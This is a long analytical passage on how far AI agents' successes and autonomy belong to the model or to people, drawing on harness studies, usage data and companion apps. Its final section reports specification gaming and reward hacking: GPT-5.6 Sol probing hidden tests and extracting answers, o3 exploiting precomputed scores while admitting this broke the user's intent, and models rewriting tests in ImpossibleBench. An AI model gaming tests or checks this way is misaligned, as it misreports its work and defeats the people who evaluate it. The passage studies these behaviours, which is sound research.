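The amount of support people give an agent varies. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that for one set of protein designs, Anthropic supplied a prompt of roughly 16,000 words, up to 12,500 hours on high-end processors, and established open-source design tools. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, supplied much less when he asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem about the zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers. According to Anthropic,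 Claude tried 650 ideas without success, and Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half, it coordinated about 60 subagents and improved a longstanding lower bound related to the function.

Sumner's messages in between were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. Measuring how much they helped would require running the same session many times with and without them. Researchers who used Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptographic schemes had a similar experience. Willison (2026) quotes their prompts, in which one researcher complains that models assume the problem is impossible and "need a good amount of prompting". Other messages insist on the original target. In these prompts, people contribute a goal and persistence, but hardly any mathematics.

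Feedback affects which tasks agents succeed at. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where people or programs can check a result fairly quickly, such as mathematics.

### One model in several harnesses

SWE-agent, which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton University built in 2024, is an early demonstration that the harness matters. They designed it for SWE-bench, a test in which an agent must fix real problems that users reported in open-source software. On a set of 300 of these problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 percent with an ordinary command line and 18 percent with SWE-agent. The improvements were modest conveniences, such as a file viewer that showed about 100 lines at a time and an editor that refused any change containing a syntax error. Without the syntax check, the score fell to 15 percent.

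Two years later, METR (2026) found no such advantage for more elaborate harnesses. METR normally runs models in one of two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR compared these with Claude Code and Codex, the commercial harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned to their own models, by measuring the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex.

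To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recomputed the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of them, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code also barely changed its time horizon.

Judging from the transcripts, one reason may be that GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report and an offer to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and often check in on the agent's work. A test without users therefore leaves out the check-ins the designers had counted on.

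This may also explain why *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reaches the opposite conclusion. It credits much of the real-world improvement between April and December 2025 to Claude Code and Codex rather than to better models. It also criticizes METR for not testing these tools, which is mistaken, since METR had already tried them with a few earlier models and seen no major gains. But the software engineers whose experience it cites may still be right, because a harness that lets an engineer follow and interrupt the work could improve what the engineer and agent accomplish together without making the agent better by itself.

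METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If so, the best harness depends on the model. The relational prediction is stronger, that the best model depends on the harness, and testing it requires a score for every pairing of model and harness. Leaderboards have begun to collect such data. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2025. It evaluates agents uniformly on nine benchmarks, covering areas such as software engineering, web navigation and customer service, and analyzes their logs automatically. Kapoor and colleagues were also concerned that agents differ in cost, depending partly on their scaffolding. Comparisons of harnesses need to account for this, because one harness may outperform another with the same model partly by spending more.

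Sometimes a single tool matters more than the choice of model. Anthropic describes a test in which agents from several developers had to retrieve genetic sequences from the NCBI Virus database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent when the researchers added gget virus, a program that fetches the records by fixed rules. On METR's tasks, by contrast, a capable model can often write whatever small program it lacks. The peculiarities of one database are harder to work out during a task, and the people who wrote gget virus had already done so.

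### Why the share may have no single value

These comparisons make it tempting to ask what share of an agent's success is due to scaffolding. An invented example shows why the question may have several correct answers. Suppose that a weak model solves 10 percent of a set of tasks without a harness and 40 percent with one, while a strong model solves 50 percent without the harness and 60 percent with it. An engineer who starts with the weak model alone and ends with the strong model in the harness gains 50 points. How many of them come from the harness depends on which change the engineer makes first:

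| Order of the changes | Points from the harness | Points from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harness first (10, then 40, then 60) | 30 | 20 |
| Model first (10, then 50, then 60) | 10 | 40 |
| Average of the two orders | 20 | 30 |

The numbers differ because many of the tasks that the weak model can do only with the harness are tasks that the strong model can do without it.

The average in the last row uses a method that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It treats both contributors evenly, and would be a sensible way to split a bonus between the two teams that built the model and the harness. But an experiment in this example would show the harness adding either 30 points or 10, not the average of 20.

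The starting point matters as much as the order. Suppose the engineer starts with nothing. A harness without a model solves no tasks, so it adds nothing if it comes first and 10 points if it comes second, for an average of 5. The model gets the other 55 points. The finished agent is the same, but the harness's share of the credit has fallen from 40 percent to about 8 percent.

More layers make this worse, since five layers have 120 possible orders. It is more useful to ask what would happen if one particular thing changed. For a company that already has the strong model and is deciding whether to maintain the harness, the relevant figure is the 10 points it would lose without it.

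### A compiler written by sixteen agents

In early 2026, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the project for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code, and their compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for three kinds of processor. InfoQ covered the project in *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). The "almost" stands for a good deal of human work, most of which Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

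Carlini chose the project and specified parts of the design. He wrote a short script that started a new session whenever an agent finished one, so nobody had to tell Claude to keep going. Most of his effort went into what he calls "the environment around Claude". He found high-quality test suites, wrote programs to check the results, and added tests as he saw what the agents were getting wrong. He kept the test output brief so it would not fill the context window. Because Claude cannot tell time and would spend hours running tests, he gave it an option to run a small sample of them. When the agents began breaking old features as they added new ones, he introduced automatic checks to prevent this.

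The agents wrote the code without internet access. No coordinating agent assigned the work, so each agent decided what to do next, claimed a task by writing a small text file, and merged its changes with the others'. An agent stuck on a bug often kept notes on failed approaches.

The clearest evidence of what the arrangement contributed came from compiling the Linux kernel. A test suite contains hundreds of separate problems, which 16 agents can divide among themselves, but compiling the kernel is one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler written by people, as a reference. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve that selection. This let the agents look for different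 bugs in different files, and Claude's compiler could eventually handle all of the files, although people had changed only the feedback and not the model or the task.

Even with better feedback, Carlini could not fix all of the compiler's remaining weaknesses, despite trying hard. On one kind of processor, it still uses GCC for part of the startup code, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimization turned off. The choice of model mattered too. Earlier models could barely produce a working compiler when Carlini gave them the same project. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Carlini was also developing the tests along the way, so the model was not the only thing that changed, but it is hard to believe that the tests account for all of the improvement.

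The agents relied on the work of GCC's human developers. They used GCC as the reference for the kernel and ran its test suite, and Carlini's demonstration used its tools for the last steps of building a program. Claude probably also learned from GCC in training. Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, reviewed the code for the software company Modular and found that its design documents showed detailed knowledge of earlier systems. He compared the result to a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write. He thought it ridiculous to criticize Claude for learning from earlier compilers, because he had learned from GCC himself.

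### An algorithm found with "no human input"

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts, so each additional switch doubles the work. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ time, meaning time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic disproved it in October 2026 with *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

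According to its provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input", and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. This is a stronger claim of autonomy during the search than Carlini could make, because he kept adjusting the tests while his agents worked.

People still contributed before the search began. Impagliazzo and Paturi had posed the question, and the paper cites 92 earlier works. Someone also had to assign the model this problem, or a list that included it. The provenance statement gives neither the prompt nor the number of other problems and attempts that led nowhere. These details would help a reader judge how often such a model succeeds, though they would not make the algorithm less impressive. A laboratory that tries a thousand problems and publishes one success has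 selected heavily.

The checking relied on people much less than usual. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirmed each step. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and models compared it with the printed version. Lean can verify that a proof establishes the theorem in its file, but not that this theorem is the one the paper announces, so a reader has to compare the two. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read the formal statements by hand. Another, Carlos Toledo, used tools written with Claude to connect the idealized computer in the proofs to an ordinary one.

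Most of the human work came afterwards, when people tried to understand the result. Hexagon, the online repository that hosts the paper, labels it as mainly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts". OpenAI's model had also found an algorithm on October 16. The model's first write-up was "completely unreadable", according to a *Science* report that Novaknown quotes, and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

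Two companies' models found such an algorithm on the same day, which is good evidence for the property view because staff at the two companies are unlikely to have supplied the same hidden assistance. A relational critic could reply that both models had learned from the same published mathematics. They had, but human mathematicians also had access to it and had not found the algorithm in 27 years.

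### What people contributed to the enzyme search

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that Anthropic's team wrote one research brief asking for new systems involving reverse transcriptases in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Nobody stepped in during the run. One agent planned and carried out each task and another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

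The system that Anthropic announced came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a pattern of repeats "by eye". Before reporting the find, it worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether any known system had similar ones and looked for earlier papers on the subject. If any part of the work was the agent's own, this was. People then reviewed the 19 reports and ran the laboratory tests, which showed that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active.

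Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist who had shared his team's research with Claude, raised the possibility of human contributions that do not appear in this account. He had worked on the enzyme system for four years, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*). In Hunt's (2026) CNN report, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

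Each suspicion would need different evidence to settle it. If people steered the agents toward the repeats, the brief and the prompts should show it. The brief, as Constantin describes it, mentions the class of enzyme but no repeats, which counts against this suspicion, although choosing reverse transcriptases had already brought the search close to Mestre's subject. If Mestre's conversations had entered Claude's training, the transcripts of the search would not reveal it, because an agent can use something it learned without any record of where it came from. Anthropic told The New York Times, whose story The Irish Times republished, that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

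Outsiders cannot check this themselves, but Anthropic could offer some evidence by asking the same model, without access to the database, what it knows about reverse transcriptases beside repeated DNA. A detailed answer would raise the suspicion that the agents relied on what the model had already learned. If the model could say little, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because models cannot always recall what they have learned. The agents may also have independently found what Mestre's team had found, since both were studying the same kind of enzyme.

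### Whether the need for scaffolding shrinks

On a fixed set of tasks, the need for a special harness seems to shrink as models improve. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by more than half in 2024, while METR's 2026 comparison found that elaborate commercial harnesses were no better than simpler ones for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The tests differed, so this evidence is only suggestive. Scores also exaggerate the trend when tasks become easy, because an agent that already solves 95 percent can gain at most 5 points from a better harness.

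But the tasks people give agents also change. Carlini's method of comparing against GCC would have done little for a model that could not come close to compiling the kernel, and it became worth inventing once Opus 4.6 was good enough to get stuck there. Here the stronger model and the scaffolding helped each other, whereas in the arithmetic example one partly replaced the other. As models improve, the human work on each project may therefore stay about the same while the projects become more ambitious. Carlini estimates that the compiler cost a fraction of what writing it himself would have cost.

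Some of the work also passes from people to machines. Sumner typed encouragement, and Carlini's script did the same job by starting the next session automatically. Agents reviewed one another's work in the enzyme search, and Lean did much of the checking of the 3-SAT proof. Other work may move into training. Developers who find that an agent gives up too early can write a reminder into the harness or train the next model on long tasks that reward persistence. That training makes the reminder unnecessary only because people did more work earlier, which a comparison of harnesses would not detect.

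Dependence on any particular harness therefore looks like a temporary feature of the engineering, and a relational critic who relied on it would have to concede more with each new model. On self-contained software tasks, the evidence already favors the property view, but the virus database shows that this is not true of every kind of work.

People make a more lasting contribution to an agent's success by choosing the problem and deciding what counts as a solution, but clients do the same for architects. Surgeons also rely on nurses, so relying on others in these ways does not distinguish machines from people. The difference between architects and agents must lie elsewhere, such as in who can refuse a commission or who is accountable when the building leaks.

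Carlini could test how much scaffolding the compiler project still needs by giving it to a newer model with only the task description, the loop and the published test suites, leaving out his other tests and the comparison with GCC. He could then record how many hours he had to spend on it. The most informative point would be when all the agents ran into the same kernel bug. If one of them started using GCC as a reference on its own, the model would be able to do something that had required a person in early 2026.

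## How much latitude people give agents in use

Few people let an agent work alone for as long as Carlini did. For an ordinary user, Claude Code usually works for less than a minute before it stops. On the property view, these stretches of work should get longer as models improve, while on the relational view they should vary widely among people who use the same model.

### What Anthropic measured

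Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude. Anthropic could see whole sessions in Claude Code, so it could time each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The API covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot link one API request to the next, so it examined 998,481 tool calls individually, each with the conversation that led up to it.

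For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying records, so Claude read them and labeled features such as how complex a task was, whether a person seemed to be involved, and how risky and autonomous an action was on a scale from 1 to 10. Many of the results depend on these labels, though turn lengths do not.

Claude classified 73 percent of tool calls as having a human in the loop. When Anthropic checked such labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was only analyzing a message somebody had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the results later, where Anthropic cannot see them. Long jobs contribute more tool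 calls than short ones, so the figure does not mean that people supervise 73 percent of agents.

A high autonomy score means only that the agent appeared to operate without explicit instructions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0, among the highest scores, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2.

### Why the longest turns grew

The median turn stayed around 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, though each release should have produced a jump if capability alone determined how long Claude worked. Anthropic suggests that regular users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it harder tasks, while the product improved.

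This is reasonable, but people learn what a new model can do over time, by giving it slightly harder jobs, so a sudden gain in capability could produce a gradual rise in turn length. The smooth curve is evidence against capability acting immediately and by itself, but capability could still be causing trust to grow slowly. Turn length also depends on speed. Anthropic sells a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 that writes 2.5 times as quickly, which can shorten a turn without any change in the work or the supervision.

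After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, though there is no sign that the models had become less able. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that people returning from the holidays had switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. It contrasts the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive promote a similar idea, and all three companies profit when people use models more. The comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because METR's five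 hours are a person's time, and there would be no gap if an agent finished such a task in 42 minutes.

Data from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence that capability matters. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, though they were also getting more practice with the tool. People outside the company are giving agents larger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026, 70.2 percent of individual Codex users had requested something that would take a person more than an hour. This figure measures what people asked for, not whether Codex succeeded.

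### Approving, interrupting and asking

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from refusing individual steps to letting the agent run and interrupting it when needed.

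Some of the rise may reflect which users stayed. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the report had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start than people who stopped using it. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the records do not show whether they were watching.

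Claude limits its own latitude when it stops to ask a question. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context (32 percent of interruptions).

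Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, provide an outside check. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and compared the Claude Code sessions among them with Anthropic's results:

| Measure | Anthropic's users | Developers who publish their logs |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
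| Turns that users interrupt | 5% (new users) to about 9% (experienced) | 4.5% |
| Claude stops to ask | More often than users interrupt | In about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt |

Both studies found that most turns are short and a few are very long. Their findings differ on who stops the work, and Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions in their data surprising. The reasons for stopping in Anthropic's study include gathering test results, so the two studies may not count the same events. Developers who publish their logs are also an unusual group. Until someone applies the same definition of stopping to both sets of records, it is unsafe to say that Claude usually notices its own uncertainty before its user does.

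The public logs also show supervision that interruption rates don't measure. After about 46 percent of prompts, users pushed back on what the agent had done by correcting it, rejecting the result or reporting a failure. A user can let an agent finish a turn without interrupting and still give it little control over the outcome.

### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures latitude by decisions instead of minutes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning (what to do, and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning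 decisions and Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions.

The exact shares depend on what the model counts as one decision. A finer list would include many small choices that no user thinks about, which would raise Claude's share. But separate data support the general division. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude submits for approval but only 3 percent of its requests to take a particular action.

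The study of 400,000 sessions also rates how expert each user seemed at the task, on five levels. A novice's prompt typically led Claude to take about five actions, and an expert's about 12. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale added about 9 percent to the number of actions, or roughly 40 percent from novice to expert. Much of the raw difference therefore seems to come from the circumstances in which experts use the tool, which makes it weaker support for the relational view than it first appears.

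The expertise ratings are also partly circular, because some of what they measure is the conversation itself. The model judged expertise by, among other things, how precisely users framed their directions, and a precise instruction probably lets an agent do more before it has to come back to the user.

### Habit, fatigue and defaults

People with access to the same models use them very differently. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of OpenAI's users over 28 days. Fewer than 1 percent of active individual users had used Codex, against 17.3 percent of people on business accounts and nearly all of OpenAI's workers. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on capability, it would be similar wherever the same model was available. Access to files, what managers expect and how well colleagues can check the work also seem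 to matter. This evidence concerns whether people use an agent at all, not how much freedom they give it once they do.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). They had planned to use the user roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which treats autonomy as a design decision, but pilot participants found the roles hard to interpret. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1 percent. The remaining 70.3 percent may reflect individual habits for particular activities or measurement error. The developers did not all use the same agents, and two people who give an agent the same freedom may choose different numbers, so the survey cannot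 show how much latitude varies for a single model.

Among these developers, those who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt someone, reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action. This seems to conflict with the findings of *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Participants in that study said they base their decisions on an action's risk, its scope and whether it fits the task. Both findings could be true if people weigh the risk when they think about a request but often approve without thinking. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

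An experiment by Anthropic supports the warning. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but that does not explain why they became less careful as the session went on.

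Anthropic used this result to justify a new default. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the same experiment, the classifier stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Someone who never changes a setting now gives Claude Code much more latitude than in February, without necessarily trusting it more. Longer turns after August will therefore be poor evidence of growing trust or capability.

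People also give agents some latitude because they don't have time to supervise them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff have begun building tools to monitor agents for them.

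### The timer and the choice

Coding agents mostly wait for instructions, but some AI companions, which people treat as friends or partners, also act while their users are away. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied how people set them up to do this. They read the code, prompts and documentation of 12 open-source projects, mostly companions and assistants built on similar mechanisms, and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. Six of the ten had no programming experience when they started.

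In these projects, code prompts the model to act and the model decides what to do. The companion pulse has a "heartbeat", a timer that starts the model when the user has sent nothing and lets it choose to explore, create, contact the user or rest. If the model chooses rest, the software still saves a short note about the interval and includes it in later heartbeats. The assistant Sentient can merge duplicate records about its user while the user is inactive.

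How much the model decides varies from project to project. In Miru, a companion, the program blocks an unrequested message if the user has recently been active. The prompt for GAIA, an assistant, instructs the model to stop without notifying the user if a background run started by mistake, but no code enforces this instruction. dylan-heartbeat sends the user's phone whatever the model writes, unless the model produces a specific marker for doing nothing. A user who gets an unwanted message cannot tell from the conversation which kind of arrangement produced it.

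One interviewee, P10, had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website, which moved her. The interviewers asked whether her feelings would change if she knew that a program or preset rule had triggered this, and she said they would not. She said the wake-up "was programmed", but her companion had chosen on the spot how to use it.

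P10 understood the mechanism, so her reaction was not a simple mistake about how the software worked. But Feng and colleagues did not run the 12 projects or verify what the interviewees said about their systems. All ten interviewees were women recruited through one social media platform, and nine described their agents as romantic partners. These interviewees were probably more inclined than most people to see an agent's actions as signs of a wish.

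The agents' behavior also influenced how much latitude people gave them. P3 deleted much of her companion's standing instructions after it complained that they were too controlling. P1 restricted hers to reading files after it altered some on her computer and broke its own messaging connection.

### What is left for the model

A prompt is as incomplete as the copier's instructions were, but the machine now works out the rest, which the copier's users had to do themselves. A narrower prompt or stricter permissions can reduce what the model decides but not eliminate it.

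On the property view, this remainder shows the model's own autonomy. Researchers could test this by giving several models P10's timer, tools and saved memories and waking each one many times. If one model regularly returned to the school and another usually sent a greeting, the difference would come from the models. If each model did something different every time, it would be harder to call the search a decision that reveals much about the model.

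A relational critic would point out that the school came from P10's own remark, and that the agent could search only because she had let it use tools. If either had been missing, the same model would have done something else. Anthropic comes close to this view in its February study, calling autonomy "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product" and "not a fixed property of a model or system". This supports the claim that nobody can determine an agent's autonomy from the model alone. But it also counts the model as a contributor, which allows for models to differ in what they contribute.

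On the attribution view, P10 made her companion the author of the search by treating it as one. Few people would see a wish in Sentient's merging of duplicate records, although a similar mechanism produces it. Carro and Lagnado's participants likewise blamed an AI more when it had chosen the crime itself. The attribution view has more trouble explaining why P10 gave her companion full credit for the search but none for waking up. Her judgment followed a real difference in how the system worked, since the timer determined the waking but not the search.

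## What specification gaming says about whose action it is

P10's companion filled in what she had left open, and she liked the result. An agent can also fill such a gap in a way that meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. AI researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the goal is a training score, though many use "reward hacking" for any cheating on a task.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had collected around 60 cases at the AI laboratory DeepMind, give an early example in *Specification gaming* (2020). Engineers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, which rises when the block sits on another. The arm instead raised that face by flipping the red block over.

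METR (2026) observed more elaborate gaming by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. On one software task, the agent used its intermediate submissions to learn about METR's hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in the same harness.

The cheating left METR without a usable time horizon for the model. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. The time horizon is the property view's best measurement, and here it depended on what people counted as doing the task.

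### Two readings of the same behavior

On the relational reading, specification gaming exposes the work of interpretation that designers normally leave to other people. No instruction is complete, as the copier's users found, and people fill the gaps because they share a sense of what the instruction is for. A person asked to stack two blocks would know that turning one over wasn't enough. The arm had only the reward, so the engineers had to write into the reward everything a person would have understood. Krakovna and colleagues list some of the missing conditions: the red block's top face has to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face has to line up with the top of the blue block. They blame the way people specified the task "rather than any flaw in the RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm".

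MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes a stranger case at OpenAI. A model used to score other models' outputs gave higher marks to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models in training learned to mention them, and developers trained further models on their outputs, until several persistently brought up such creatures. Nobody intended this, though people built every part of the process that produced it.

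On the property reading, specification gaming is the clearest case of a machine acting for itself, because the machine does something its makers did not want, using a method none of them supplied. A broken tool also disappoints its makers, but it does not find a working shortcut. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so at least the ability to game a task belongs partly to the system.

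The flipped block is weak evidence for the property reading, because the arm had no information about what the engineers wanted and so could not defy them. People also judge such solutions by whether they like them. Krakovna and colleagues compare the block with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and was pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. They place both on one spectrum of unexpected solutions and admit they have no objective way to tell good ones from bad. This fits the attribution view, which holds that a solution counts as creative or as cheating depending on whether an observer approves of it.

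Language models are a better test of where gaming comes from, because they have learned much about what people usually want. Gaming that comes from the arrangement should change with the wording of the task, the scoring and who else is involved, while gaming that comes from the model should persist across settings, whatever the instructions.

### A model that could tell it was cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes gaming by o3, an OpenAI model. On one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program and wrote one that found the answer the scoring software had already worked out. METR asked it ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. So a missing sense of purpose, which explains the flipped block, cannot explain what o3 did on this task. On some other tasks, though, o3 consistently maintained that its shortcuts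 were what the user wanted.

Telling o3 not to cheat did not help either. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. According to MIRI's copy of the results, o3 planned to game the task in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when told to use only methods the designer had likely intended. The increase could easily be chance. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still gamed it in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that this story was contrived and that o3 may not have believed it.

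All this favors the property reading, but METR's comparison of two sets of tasks favors the relational one. On a broad suite, o3 gamed 0.7 percent of runs. On a smaller set of research tasks, gaming was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually gamed every run. On the research tasks, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. METR adds that those tasks were also harder and used different scaffolding, so access to the scoring program may not fully explain the difference.

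METR also paid people to do its tasks, with bonuses for good scores, and knew of only one person who had gamed a task as the models did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and METR occasionally caught them. People also had reputations to lose. Even so, people and models faced much the same tasks and scoring, and behaved very differently.

### Changing the wording and the way out

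In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming without judging each case. They altered the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written description of what the code should do, and told the agents that the description took priority. No honest solution could pass, so any agent that passed must have gamed the tests. Some problems were short and self-contained, and others were repairs to real software with many files.

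Here are some of the results for the version in which the tests contradict each other:

| Model and tasks | What changed | Gaming before | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | Stricter wording | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short problems | Stricter wording | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, real software | Stricter wording | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, real software | Stricter wording | 55% | 50% |
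| GPT-5, real software | An option to stop and call for a person | 54% | 9% |
| o3, real software | An option to stop and call for a person | 49% | 12% |

The first row is strong evidence for the relational reading, since a few sentences removed nearly all of the gaming. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop if the tests were flawed, explain why, and not shape its code to fit them. Stricter wording reduced gaming less on real software, where GPT-5 still gamed more than half of the tasks. Two of the looser prompts produced about the same amount of gaming, although one told the agent to pass all the tests and the other told it only to follow the description. GPT-5 and o3 gamed more than 85 percent of the short problems under both, so they were treating the tests as the goal even when nobody had told them to. They had presumably learned this in training, where passing the tests earns the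 reward.

On real software, giving agents the option to call for a person reduced gaming more than stricter wording did. In the standard setup, an agent had to keep going for a fixed number of turns and received a report on each failed attempt. Letting agents resubmit like this raised gaming from 33 to 38 percent on average. The new option gave agents something like an employee's ability to ask about a contradictory assignment. In the terms of conversation analysis, it let them start a repair. Much of what looked like determination to cheat in the OpenAI models therefore came from a setup that gave them no good alternative.

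The same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models cheated using a mix of four methods, while the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly rewrote the tests. Making the tests read-only was therefore particularly effective against Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero for every model, but this only shows that agents cannot exploit tests they cannot access. It also made the models worse at the original problems.

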